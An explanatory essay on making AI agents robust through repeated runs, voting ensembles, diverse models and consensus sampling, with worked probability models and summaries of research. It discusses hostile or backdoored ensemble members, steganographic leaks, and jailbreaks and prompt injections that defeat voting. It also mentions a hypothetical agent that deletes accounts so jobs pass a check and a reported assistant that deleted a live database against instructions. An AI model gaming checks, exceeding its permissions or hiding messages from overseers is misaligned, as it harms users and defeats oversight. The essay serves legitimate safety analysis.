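# Can a single advanced AI agent be made robust through redundancy, ensembles and selection among variants?

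## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, together with the program, memory and tools that let it act over many steps. Someone gives it a goal, such as rebooking a flight or fixing a bug, and it searches, runs commands, fills in forms and reads the results to pursue that goal. Because agents act as well as answer, their mistakes can cost money or destroy data. Developers can try to reduce these mistakes with methods from older engineering. They can run the agent several times and put the results to a vote, combine several different models, or produce many variants and keep the one that does best in testing. Researchers disagree about how much such measures can achieve, and about whether the same effort would do more good in protections around the agent.

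They also disagree about what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, looked for four properties rather than choosing a single definition. A product had to work with little human oversight, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, be able to change things on a computer, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and the Perplexity Comet browser all qualified. Nearly all of the 30 products run on just three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a customer who combines agents from two companies may well be paying for the same model twice.

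How much a failure matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

### Four kinds of failure

Some failures are random slips, where the agent fails a task it usually completes. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, looked for slips by giving 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tasks five times. The tasks came from two standard tests: GAIA, which covers web research and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. The group set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's output, to zero where it could. The runs still differed, for reasons such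 as rounding in the arithmetic and changing load on the servers. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs, and this was true of the newest models too.

Other failures are systematic errors, which recur whenever the same input does. A success rate alone cannot separate them from slips, so the Princeton group also computed a measure they call outcome consistency. For each task, they took the share *p* of runs that succeeded and calculated (2*p* − 1)², then averaged this over all tasks. Two agents can both succeed in 80 per cent of their runs but differ in consistency. If one always solves the same four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest, *p* is 1 or 0 on every task and its consistency is 1. If the other has an 80 per cent chance on every task, its consistency is 0.36. The less consistent agent is the better candidate for a vote, because extra runs will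 mostly produce right answers, while the consistent agent will repeat the same wrong answers on the tasks it fails.

A third kind of failure occurs when someone deliberately looks for a way to cause it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page or file that the agent reads while working. The average failure rate is a poor guide to these attacks, because an input that would appear once in a billion ordinary requests hardly matters until an attacker finds it and can send it every time. The Princeton measurements exclude deliberate attacks.

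Finally, an agent can have the wrong aims and work competently towards something its user did not intend. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could score well on all their measures and still pursue the wrong aims. Repeating the run helps little if every copy has the same aim, and greater competence makes the result worse.

A single incident seldom shows whether a failure was a slip or an error that would recur in every similar session. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. Only repeated runs or a close study of the logs could show which kind of failure this was. The kind of failure also does not determine how severe it is. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, reports that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser's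 Princeton group kept severity out of its overall score because an average would hide the one catastrophic run in a hundred.

### Redundancy and its relatives

Redundancy means having more than one part able to do the same job, so that one failure need not be fatal. For example, a traveller with an early flight might set two alarm clocks. If both clocks run off the same socket, a power cut stops them both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together for one shared reason. Diversity, which here means difference in how the parts fail, protects against this. Running one of the clocks on a battery would provide diversity against a power cut, but using two mains clocks of different makes would not.

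An ensemble is a set of members with a rule that combines their outputs into one, such as voting or averaging. In a panel of judges scoring a dive, each judge is a member. In an AI agent, the members may be runs of one model, different models or whole programs. The co-failure rate is the share of inputs on which every member is wrong. It limits how accurate voting can be, because a vote can only choose among the answers the members supply.

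In selection, by contrast, the developer produces many variants, tests them and keeps those that do best. The discarded variants cannot correct the mistakes of those that were kept, so the agent's robustness depends on how closely the tests resembled its actual work.

A system-level safeguard is a protection outside the agent. A household fuse, for example, limits the damage a faulty toaster can do to the house without improving the toaster. For agents, these safeguards include limited permissions, isolation from other systems, filters and human approval. The principles for agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include safeguards such as least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task requires), interruptibility and human oversight.

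These definitions need a boundary between one agent and several. If three runs vote on the next command and the program carries out the winner, the three runs are members of one agent, because together they produce one action. A separate filter that inspects the command and can block it does a different job from the members, so it counts as a safeguard outside the agent, even when it is itself a language model. Two systems that each take their own actions, such as one buying and one selling, are two agents.

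Some designs are hard to classify as either part of the agent or a safeguard outside it. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, runs several identical AI components on the same input and accepts a result only if they agree. An operator can review cases where they disagree. CSIRO gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot, which has two AI chips that must reach a consensus. The components vote, but the vote can end in no action, as with a filter. The simplest reading treats the agreement rule as part of the agent, because the components all do the same job, and the operator as a safeguard outside it. On either reading, the system accepts a mistake if all the components make it together.

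### Reliability and robustness

Standards bodies distinguish reliability from robustness, though the two words are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definitions from an international standard. It defines reliability as performance without failure "under given conditions" and robustness as performance that holds up "under a variety of circumstances". So an agent's reliability is how often it succeeds under the conditions it was tested in, and its robustness is how well that success holds up under new conditions or deliberate attack. Usage varies, though. NIST covers attacks mostly under security and resilience, and Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one component of reliability.

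An exchange from early 2026 shows why the difference matters. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes (2026) asked whether the practices used for space probes and missile guidance, including redundancy, could carry over to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Byrnes is a safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm. He thought these practices were indispensable, but not yet achievable, for an AI that founds and runs a company by itself for years.

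A commenter objected to the scale of the example, arguing that nobody rejects vehicle engineering because it cannot deal with everything that cars do to society. The commenter thought a better goal was very high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as a 99.99 per cent success rate for a single pass of a language model on certain kinds of hacks. This would not solve the problems of large, complex systems, but it might be a big part of the solution. The commenter guessed that the disagreement was about whether reliable parts are worth much if everything that matters happens at the scale of the whole system.

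Byrnes instead attributed the problem to distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use. He compared the proposal to a plan for engineering cars that will only ever drive on a dry, warm, indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. If one of those cars were driven at high speed in cold rain, its reliability might drop from 99.99 per cent to 10 per cent or to zero. Complexity would not explain the failure, since even a single car would fail. He was willing to believe that language models could reach 99.99 per cent reliability on a specific job in a specific situation, but he thought they were much weaker in strange situations. His evidence was that years of work had not produced a model that nobody could jailbreak.

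The commenter's case is stronger than the image of the indoor track suggests, because much paid work takes place under controlled conditions. An airline can decide which requests reach its booking agent and pass the unusual ones to a person. For that airline, a tenfold cut in errors on routine bookings is worth having, however the agent performs elsewhere. The Princeton tests partly support both sides. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data, most models did almost as well as before, though these disturbances were fairly mild. When they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, some models did noticeably worse, so a customer's choice of words can be enough to take some agents outside the conditions they handle well.

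Much therefore depends on whether the operator can keep the conditions of use close to the test conditions. This is hard when there is an attacker, because the attacker chooses the conditions of use.

In other comments on the post, Troynikov suggested engineering around quantities that people can measure even if they cannot predict the AI's behaviour, such as the computing power and electricity available to it. Someone with a background in large distributed computer systems argued that if 99.9 per cent of AI instances had the right aims, or if all of them had the right aims 99.9 per cent of the time, the problem would start to resemble the familiar one of building reliable systems from unreliable components. A majority can outvote one bad instance in a thousand, but voting would not help in the second case if all the instances went wrong at the same moment.

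There are three broad positions in the debate. The hopeful one is that an agent with enough members can be far more dependable than any of them, provided their failures are separate enough. The sceptical one, which is close to Byrnes's, is that neither extra copies nor extra tests can show that an agent will be dependable in new conditions unless people understand how it works well enough to predict what it will do there. The system-first position, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply chiefly to misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, is that safety depends on the setting in which people use a model, so most of the defences have to be outside the model.

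### Two yardsticks and a running example

A combination can be compared with its average member or with its best member. Suppose three models answer 70, 80 and 90 per cent of questions correctly and their vote gets 84 per cent. The vote beats the average of 80 but not the best model, which would also have cost less to run alone. Which comparison matters depends on what the owner knows. An owner who doesn't know which model is best can expect only the average from picking one at random, and so gains from the vote. An owner who has tested the models properly and knows which is best should compare the vote with that model. With repeated runs of a single model, the two comparisons are the same, because no run can be expected in advance to do better than another.

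The arithmetic uses one example, in which an agent has to move a company's customer accounts from an old database to a new one. The job takes 1,000 steps, the agent errs on average on one step in 1,000, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. The last assumption is harsh but not absurd, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading systems still struggled with.

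Four very different agents could have that error rate. The first occasionally miscopies a digit, at random steps. The second mishandles every account that has two surnames in one field, which is one account in 1,000. The third works perfectly until it reads an account in which a customer has typed a hidden instruction into the address line. The fourth has learned to get jobs marked as complete, and occasionally deletes an account that would fail the final check. Suppose the owner can run every step three times and take a majority vote. The owner can calculate how much the vote will reduce errors from the error rate alone only for the first agent, because its errors are random.

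## What probability theory says about copies and votes

Suppose an agent works out each action three times and carries out the version that at least two runs produce. Let *p* be the chance that a single run gets the action wrong, and suppose that the runs fail independently, meaning that a mistake in one run doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The vote fails if exactly two runs are wrong or all three are. There are three ways to pick the two wrong runs, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three runs are wrong with probability *p*³. The vote's failure rate is therefore 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

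If each run makes an error once in 1,000 steps on average, the vote is wrong about three times in a million. Over the 1,000 steps of the database job, a single run gets everything right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With a vote at every step, the probability is 99.7 per cent.

The timing of the vote matters too. Suppose instead that three agents each do the whole job alone and vote only on the finished databases. Each database has a 37 per cent chance of being right, but the chance that at least two of the three are right is only 31 per cent. If each database is right with probability *p*, a majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is lower than *p* when *p* is below one half, so the late vote does worse here than a single agent.

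The French mathematician Condorcet studied the general case in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers. If the members judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, or almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a group of three and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101.

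Weighted votes can be more accurate than equal votes when members differ in ability. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) starts from a result proved by Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. If the members are independent and their abilities are known, the best rule weights each vote by the member's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of being right to its chance of being wrong. Suppose one model is right 95 per cent of the time and two others are each right 70 per cent of the time. Their weights are 2.94, 0.85 and 0.85, so the best rule follows the strong model even when both weak ones disagree. With equal votes, the three would be right only 89 per cent of the time, six points worse than the strong model alone. An owner who doesn't know the members' abilities has to estimate them, and no single rule is then best for every possible set of abilities.

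### A voter that can fail

In January 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann gave a series of lectures on how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes malfunction. The written version, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann 1952), was printed in 1956. It uses a part he called a majority organ, which has three input lines and outputs whichever signal at least two of them carry. Suppose each line is wrong with probability η, and the organ itself malfunctions with probability ε, which reverses its output. If the errors on the three lines are independent and the organ malfunctions independently of them, the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). The term 3η² − 2η³ is the probability that at least two lines are wrong, and the rest of the expression accounts for the organ's own malfunctions.

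Von Neumann then analysed a chain of votes, each feeding its output into the next. If ε is below one-sixth, the error settles slightly above ε. For example, a voter that malfunctions 8 per cent of the time leaves a long-run error of about 10 per cent. If ε is one-sixth or more, the error drifts towards one half, which is no better than a coin toss. More reliable members therefore cannot bring the error below the voter's own error rate.

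In the database job, a voter that picks the wrong version once in 1,000 steps brings the chance of success back down to 37 per cent, even if the members are nearly perfect. With a voter that errs once in 100,000 steps, the chance is about 98.7 per cent. A short program can compare two database rows character by character that accurately. It is harder to decide whether two differently worded emails to a customer mean the same thing, and if a language model makes that decision, the voter may be about as unreliable as the members.

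Von Neumann's result also depends on independence. Without it, he could guarantee only that the output error is at most ε + 3η, which is larger than the error on the inputs. Under that bound, errors can build up with every step, and a long chain may end in nonsense. Much of his lecture was therefore about how to keep the errors independent. His first construction built everything before each vote in triplicate, so each added stage roughly tripled the number of parts, and he called it impractical. His next design carried each signal on a large bundle of lines and shuffled the lines between stages, so that errors with a common origin would seldom enter the same vote. An agent whose three runs read the same instructions, history and web page has no equivalent of this shuffling.

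### Causes that the members share

Now suppose one error in ten in the database job has a cause that affects all three runs, such as an ambiguous line in the instructions. Each run still errs on one step in 1,000. The vote corrects nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones, which occur on one step in 10,000. The chance of finishing the job correctly falls from 99.7 per cent to about 90 per cent.

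Reliability engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model. The factor β is the share of a member's failures that strike all the members together, in this case 0.1. The failure rate of the vote is then roughly β*p* + 3(1 − β)²*p*². As the members improve, *p* falls, and the second term falls much faster than the first because it contains the square of *p*. Most of the remaining errors are then shared, as the following figures show.

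| Error rate of each member | Improvement from voting if all failures are separate | Improvement if one failure in ten is shared | Part of the remaining errors that is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.6 times | 3.1 times | 31% |
| 1 in 100 | 34 times | 8.1 times | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 334 times | 9.8 times | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,334 times | 10 times | 99.8% |

In this model, voting can reduce a single member's error rate by at most a factor of 1/β, however many members vote. Even with a thousand members, the database job would succeed at most 90.5 per cent of the time. Halving the shared errors, for instance by rewriting the ambiguous instruction, would raise the success rate with just three members to about 95 per cent.

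The arithmetic does not supply a value for β, but *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), a report on the safety of self-driving vehicles, offers a rough guide. It notes that in experiments with conventional software, adding a second, separately written program cut the failure rate by one or two orders of magnitude on average. For very reliable programs, that would correspond to a β between about 0.01 and 0.1. But different people wrote those programs, and three runs of one model may have much more in common. For the agent that mishandles every account with two surnames, β is 1 and voting does not help.

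The beta-factor model is also crude, because it assumes that each failure affects either one member or all of them. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) doubted that any single correlation number could describe how programs fail together, since the chance of a common mistake probably varies between inputs, and they proposed a model that includes this variation.

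### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Probability applies to software failures because the inputs arrive unpredictably, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. A program makes the same mistake every time it is given the same input, but nobody can predict when the next input that triggers the fault will arrive, so the failures look random to the user. For example, an account with two surnames turns up about once in 1,000, at unpredictable times.

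Eckhardt and Lee, who were working at NASA's Langley Research Center, imagined the whole population of programmers who might have written a given program. For each input *x*, they let θ(*x*) be the proportion of those programmers whose programs would fail on it. This number measures how difficult the input is. If someone picks two programs at random from the population, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². The overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ² over the inputs that occur in use. By the definition of variance, this average equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. Since the average of θ is just *p*, the failure rate of a typical program, the result is:

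joint failure rate = *p*² + variance of θ

Independence would predict *p*² alone. A variance cannot be negative, so two separately written programs fail together, on average, at least as often as independence predicts, even if the programmers never met or read the same textbook. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26 per cent of the time instead of 25.

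The effect is larger when failures are rare and concentrated. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no program failed on about 99 per cent of inputs, but a tenth of programs failed on the hardest inputs, which made up one in 100,000. The average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs cut this rate about a hundredfold, whereas it would have fallen more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, while five would be enough under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty is distributed in real software, so these figures only show what could happen. The best-known test of the independence assumption, which Knight and Leveson published in 1986, found far more joint failures than independence predicts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found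 the same in programs written by AI.

The model also fits repeated runs of one agent, with θ(*x*) as the share of runs that fail on task *x*. Two runs fail together at a rate equal to the average failure rate minus (1 − *C*)/4, where *C* is the outcome consistency that Rabanser's Princeton group measured. The two agents compared earlier both fail in 20 per cent of runs. Two runs of either agent would fail together on 20 per cent of tasks if *C* were 1, and on 4 per cent, as independence predicts, if it were 0.36. Five runs per task give only a rough estimate of *C*, but that would be enough for a developer to judge whether repetition is worth paying for.

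Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard and the members never fail on the others. If each member fails independently on half of the hard inputs, its overall failure rate is 0.5 per cent. A majority vote of three is also wrong on half of the hard inputs, so its failure rate is still 0.5 per cent. If failures were independent across all inputs, the vote would fail on only 0.0075 per cent of them, a 67-fold improvement. The vote does help if members fail on only a tenth of the hard inputs, cutting the overall failure rate from 0.1 to 0.028 per cent, but it raises the rate from 0.9 to 0.97 per cent if they fail on 90 per cent of them.

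Condorcet's theorem explains all three cases when applied to each input separately, because voting makes the more common answer on that input more likely to win. As the number of members grows, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which most members fail. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting cannot raise the average failure rate if no input causes more than half the population of programs to fail. They also constructed a case in which reliability peaked at seven programs and fell as more were added. They thought it "perhaps highly unlikely" that voting would be worse than a single program, since that requires inputs on which most programmers go wrong. Runs of a single model meet this condition more easily, because a systematic error appears in nearly every run.

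These results are averages over all the teams that chance might pick. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, and an owner can discover this by testing them together. The results also assume that inputs arrive at random with fixed frequencies, which is not true when an attacker chooses them. In the case where members fail on half of the hard inputs, an attacker who sends only hard inputs succeeds half the time instead of 0.5 per cent of the time.

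### Different methods and different agents

Eckhardt and Lee drew all the programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that have to use different methods, so each input has a separate difficulty for method A and method B. The rate of joint failure is the average of the product of the two difficulties, which equals *p*ₐ*p*ᵦ plus their covariance (a measure of how far they rise and fall together). Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

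In the database job, a language model might miscopy a long account number but handle an address in an unusual layout. A conventional script would copy every number correctly but fail on the address. Two independent methods would occasionally fail on the same item, but these two might never do so. In that case, adding a third method that failed only on items the other two got right would make a majority vote always correct.

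*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* mentions different programming languages and testing techniques as ways for a project to force such diversity, but nothing guarantees a negative covariance. Some of the difficulty lies in the method and some in the task itself, so an ambiguous instruction can cause the model, the script and a human clerk all to fail. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest this as one reason separate teams make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Miller could work out the best way to assign methods in certain cases where a system needs only one working program out of several. For a two-out-of-three vote, they found no simple rule without conditions that nobody can check in practice.

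A theorem from 2014 is a stronger argument for diversity. In *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*, Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues studied teams of programs that play Go. In their model, each agent starts with a biased ranking of the possible moves in a position, which is the same in every run. In each run, random noise is added to the ranking before the agent votes. A uniform team consists of copies of one agent, which share its bias and differ only in the noise, while a diverse team consists of different agents, each with its own bias.

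Under the theorem, a uniform team's error rate never falls below some fixed level, however many copies it has. Extra copies average out the noise, but the team converges on the agent's favourite move, which the agent's biases make wrong in some positions. A diverse team approaches perfect play as it grows, because its members' biases average out too.

The theorem makes a strong assumption about the diverse team, although the authors describe their assumptions as mild and three standard models of noisy rankings satisfy them. In every position, each agent's bias must be a separate random draw that leans towards the better moves. This rules out positions that mislead most agents in the same way, which are the hard inputs on which voting fails in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Someone who doubts that different language models have separate biases can accept the theorem and still expect little from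 combining those models.

The experimental results in the same paper fell between the two predictions. Jiang and colleagues made variants of Fuego, a strong Go program, by randomly changing its settings, and had teams of them play the original Fuego on a small board. With five agents, the diverse and uniform teams both won about 40 per cent of games. With 25 agents, the diverse team won 57 per cent and the uniform team 45.9 per cent. The original Fuego was stronger than any of the variants, so the larger diverse team beat the best single program. However, each uniform team was made of copies of one randomly chosen variant, so the experiment does not show that a diverse team beats 25 copies of the original.

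The diverse team also remained far from perfect. The paper suggests that there may be positions that all the variants play badly, since they are versions of one program. It adds that a single bad move can lose a game, while its theorem treats each position separately. This limitation also matters for an agent that takes many steps, because an early mistake changes the situations it meets later.

### Failing to act and acting wrongly

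The calculations so far treat all mistakes as equal. An agent can fail to act when it should, or act when it should not, and the rule for combining members determines how often each happens. Suppose three independent members each have a 1 per cent chance of missing a necessary action and a 1 per cent chance of proposing a harmful one.

| Rule | Fails to act when it should | Acts when it should not |
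|---|---|---|
| Any one member can act | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

Letting any member act alone makes sense for smoke alarms, because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm, but it is dangerous for an agent that can delete customer accounts, and adding members increases the danger. If each of 100 copies independently has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deleting accounts, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. Copies reduce wrongful actions only if the system requires several of them to agree before acting, and even then shared causes of error limit the benefit. Requiring three copies to agree would reduce wrongful actions from 1 per cent to one in a million if their errors were independent, but only to about 0.1 per cent if one wrongful proposal in ten had a cause that affected all three.

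Bloomfield and colleagues ran into this problem with a self-driving golf cart. A single brake signal brought the cart to a complete stop, and it sometimes braked for an object at a safe distance because its distance readings varied between camera frames. They proposed braking only after several signals in a row. This would prevent some false stops, but the cart would take longer to react to a real obstacle. Consecutive frames from one camera are also not independent, so a reflection that causes false readings for a second could still stop the cart.

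How serious a drawback it is to require agreement depends on what the system can do when its members disagree. Eckhardt and Lee counted every lost majority as a failure because they had flight control in mind, and an aircraft cannot pause while someone investigates. The golf cart had two ways of measuring distance, and when they disagreed there was no majority to follow, so its designers had to decide in advance which one to trust. The database job can wait, so if its three runs propose different changes to an account, the agent can leave that account alone and pass it to a person, who will have about three accounts to look at in a job of 1,000 steps.

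## Ensemble designs that come with a proof

A majority vote needs answers that match, as two correct database rows do. If three runs each write an email to a customer, or plan the whole migration, they may produce three good answers that share almost no wording, so no majority exists. Several researchers have designed ensembles for this situation and given mathematical arguments, some more rigorous than others, for how safe the ensembles would be.

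### Three agents that deliberate

In October 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a problem he called reliability amplification. He hoped to build strong AI systems by combining many calls to weaker ones. Errors accumulate in such combinations, as they do over the steps of the database job, so he wanted a procedure that would bring the failure rate back down.

In his model, each newly started agent is hostile with a small probability ε and otherwise sound. The system starts three agents, which discuss the task and each propose an action. Each agent then approves every proposal it finds acceptable. The system carries out the proposal with the most approvals and breaks ties at random.

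At least two of the three agents are hostile with probability of about 3ε². Christiano accepted failure in these cases because they are very rare. Exactly one is hostile with probability of about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would then choose the hostile one a third of the time, giving a failure rate of about ε, no better than a single agent. The design helps only if the two sound agents can recognise a good proposal. If they always can, the failure rate falls to the order of ε², as it does in a majority vote. With ε at 1 per cent, that is about 0.03 per cent. If a lone hostile agent's proposal is still chosen one time in ten, the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent, so the improvement is threefold instead of more than thirtyfold.

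Christiano called ε² the best case and thought the problem was impossible without further assumptions. He gave the example of a task with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy of the agent picks one of the 100 at random. If the copies with good answers have no way to agree with one another, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no voting scheme can get the failure rate below 1 per cent.

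A task with many steps needs more than agreement on single actions. Suppose one agent plans to move the customer accounts one at a time, another plans to export them all to a file first, and a third plans to build the new database around the invoices. Once the system takes the first step of one plan, it depends on the agent that made that plan, because the other two don't know how it continues. Christiano proposed that the agents work out a common plan that any of them could continue if another failed.

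Christiano also assumed that the agents have about the same ability. Drawing three agents instead of one roughly triples the chance of including a hostile one. The other two can resist it if it is no cleverer than they are, but a much cleverer agent can steer them towards whichever of their two proposals has a flaw they would miss, and the group may then do worse than a single agent. Even when the group works well, deliberation takes time the agents could have spent on the task, so he expected the group to be more reliable but less capable.

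A reader objected that, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the scheme does harm on questions where nearly every copy fails. Christiano's definition excludes this case, because it requires a sound agent to behave well on every input. The reader then wondered where the small failure probability could come from if no input causes it. The assumption that no input causes failure is reasonable for an agent that occasionally miscopies a digit, but not for one that obeys a hidden instruction in an address line, since all three agents will read the same address.

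Christiano treated rare bad inputs as a separate problem, security amplification, where the goal is to make such inputs harder to find. He suggested splitting each input into small pieces so that no copy reads all of it, which might prevent any copy from seeing a dangerous phrase intact. He later added a note that this method could not work on its own.

### Consensus sampling

A newer design, from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), does not require members to judge one another's proposals. It targets harms that no inspector can find by looking at an output, such as steganography, the hiding of a secret message in ordinary-looking text or images. Cryptographers have proved that even a superintelligent reviewer could not detect some forms of steganography from the output alone. But a language model also assigns a probability to every output it might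 produce, and a model that hides a message assigns the output containing it a much higher probability than honest models do.

The algorithm takes *k* models, the number *s* of them that the owner hopes are safe, and a limit of *R* rounds. In each round it picks a model at random, draws one output from it, and computes the probability that each of the *k* models assigns to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all *k*. If it rejects the output, it starts another round, and after *R* rejections it abstains, giving no answer.

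Suppose there are three models, the owner hopes that two are safe, and the possible outputs are A, B and a harmful one, X.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of the two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 75% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 75% |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0 | 0% |

Picking a model at random would produce X 27 per cent of the time. Consensus sampling never accepts X, because two models give it zero probability. Each round produces an answer 55 per cent of the time, the sum of the column for the two lowest. With five rounds the algorithm abstains about 1.8 per cent of the time, so an agent using it for the database job would hand about 18 accounts in 1,000 to a person.

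The central theorem states that, for any set of harmful outputs, the chance that the algorithm produces one of them is at most *R* times the average chance for the *s* safest models. Nobody has to know which models those are or define harm in advance. In a single round, the chance of drawing and accepting a given output equals the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, which cannot exceed the average for any group of *s* models, including the safest. Each further round adds at most the same amount. If the safe models each produce something harmful once in a million times and *R* is 5, the risk is at most five in a million, however badly the other models behave and however closely they coordinate.

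The guarantee's value depends on the assumption about *s*. Suppose model 2 adopts the same probabilities as model 3. The two lowest figures for X are now 0 and 0.8, so their average is 0.4, while A and B average 0.1 each. Two-thirds of the algorithm's answers are then X. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees very little because the two safest models now have an average risk of 40 per cent. A more pessimistic owner could have set *s* to 1. X would again be impossible, but only one round in five would end in an answer, and a single hostile model could block every answer by assigning zero probability to any answer the others might give.

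Kalai and colleagues accept that the method discards good answers that only one model can find, because that model might also be the malicious one. They give the example of a random-number generator that NIST adopted as a standard. It looked like the most elegant design available, but years later it turned out to contain a backdoor that the US National Security Agency had planted.

They expect their algorithm to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. An attacker who secretly trains a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger would have to plant the same trigger in more than *k* − *s* of the models. A jailbreak doesn't require access to training, and some jailbreaks work on many models from different companies. If the same prompt jailbreaks most of the models, the harmful output is the consensus. The same reasoning applies to a prompt injection that reaches all the models.

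The proof also limits how much information a hostile minority can leak. In effect, the minority can only choose one of *R* samples from the safe models, or none, and that choice carries at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits, which is two bits per answer with three rounds. But the limit applies to each prompt separately, so both leaks and risks add up. A hostile model would need at least 34 answers to pass on a 20-digit card number, and the database job has 1,000 steps. The risk of five in a million rises to as much as 0.5 per cent over the job, if the safe models stay equally safe on everything they read during it. The paper leaves open whether the method can be extended to agents.

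### The need for overlap

An algorithm that always abstains is safe but useless. How often consensus sampling gives an answer depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. It is 1 if the safe models are identical and 0 if they have no outputs in common. In the example, models 1 and 2 overlap by 0.4 on A and 0.5 on B, for a total of 0.9. If a majority of the models are safe, each round gives an answer with a probability of at least the overlap divided by *s*, whatever the other models do. In the example, this probability is at least 45 per cent, and exactly 45 per cent if model 3 always answers X.

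For long texts, even two harmless models can overlap very little. Suppose one model writes "begin" 60 per cent of the time and "start" 40 per cent, while the other does the opposite. They overlap by 80 per cent on one such choice, 53 per cent after ten independent choices, and about 4 per cent after 100, although both words mean the same thing. Good models overlap somewhat more than this, because a model tends to keep to a convention used earlier in the text. Still, in earlier experiments, Vyas and colleagues, whose work on copyright protection inspired the algorithm, found very little overlap even between language models trained by the same method.

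Models overlap much more easily on short answers. If an agent has to decide only whether to delete an account, two models that reach the same decision overlap almost completely. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives an idea of how often models agree on short answers. Four models from different families were unanimous on 85 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics, and 99.5 per cent of those answers were right. Because the models shared errors, their unanimous answers were right only 77 per cent of the time on GPQA, which tests scientific knowledge, and 70 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge. So models can overlap enough for consensus sampling to give an answer, and that answer can still be wrong.

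Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap in longer texts. A small model, too weak to hide a message, could write the text using short hints from several large models, and the large models would then check the result. Another option is to multiply every chance of acceptance by a fixed number, up to 100 per cent. This produces more answers but raises the upper limit on the risk by the same factor.

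The paper's own experiments show that the algorithm does what the theorem predicts when overlap is high. In the first, each output was a string of 64 random bits. One safe source chose 0 and 1 with equal probability, the other slightly favoured 1s, and an unsafe source hid a message of up to 16 bits at secret positions. The algorithm suppressed longer messages more strongly. A one-bit message mostly got through, but one also appears by chance in half of all safe strings.

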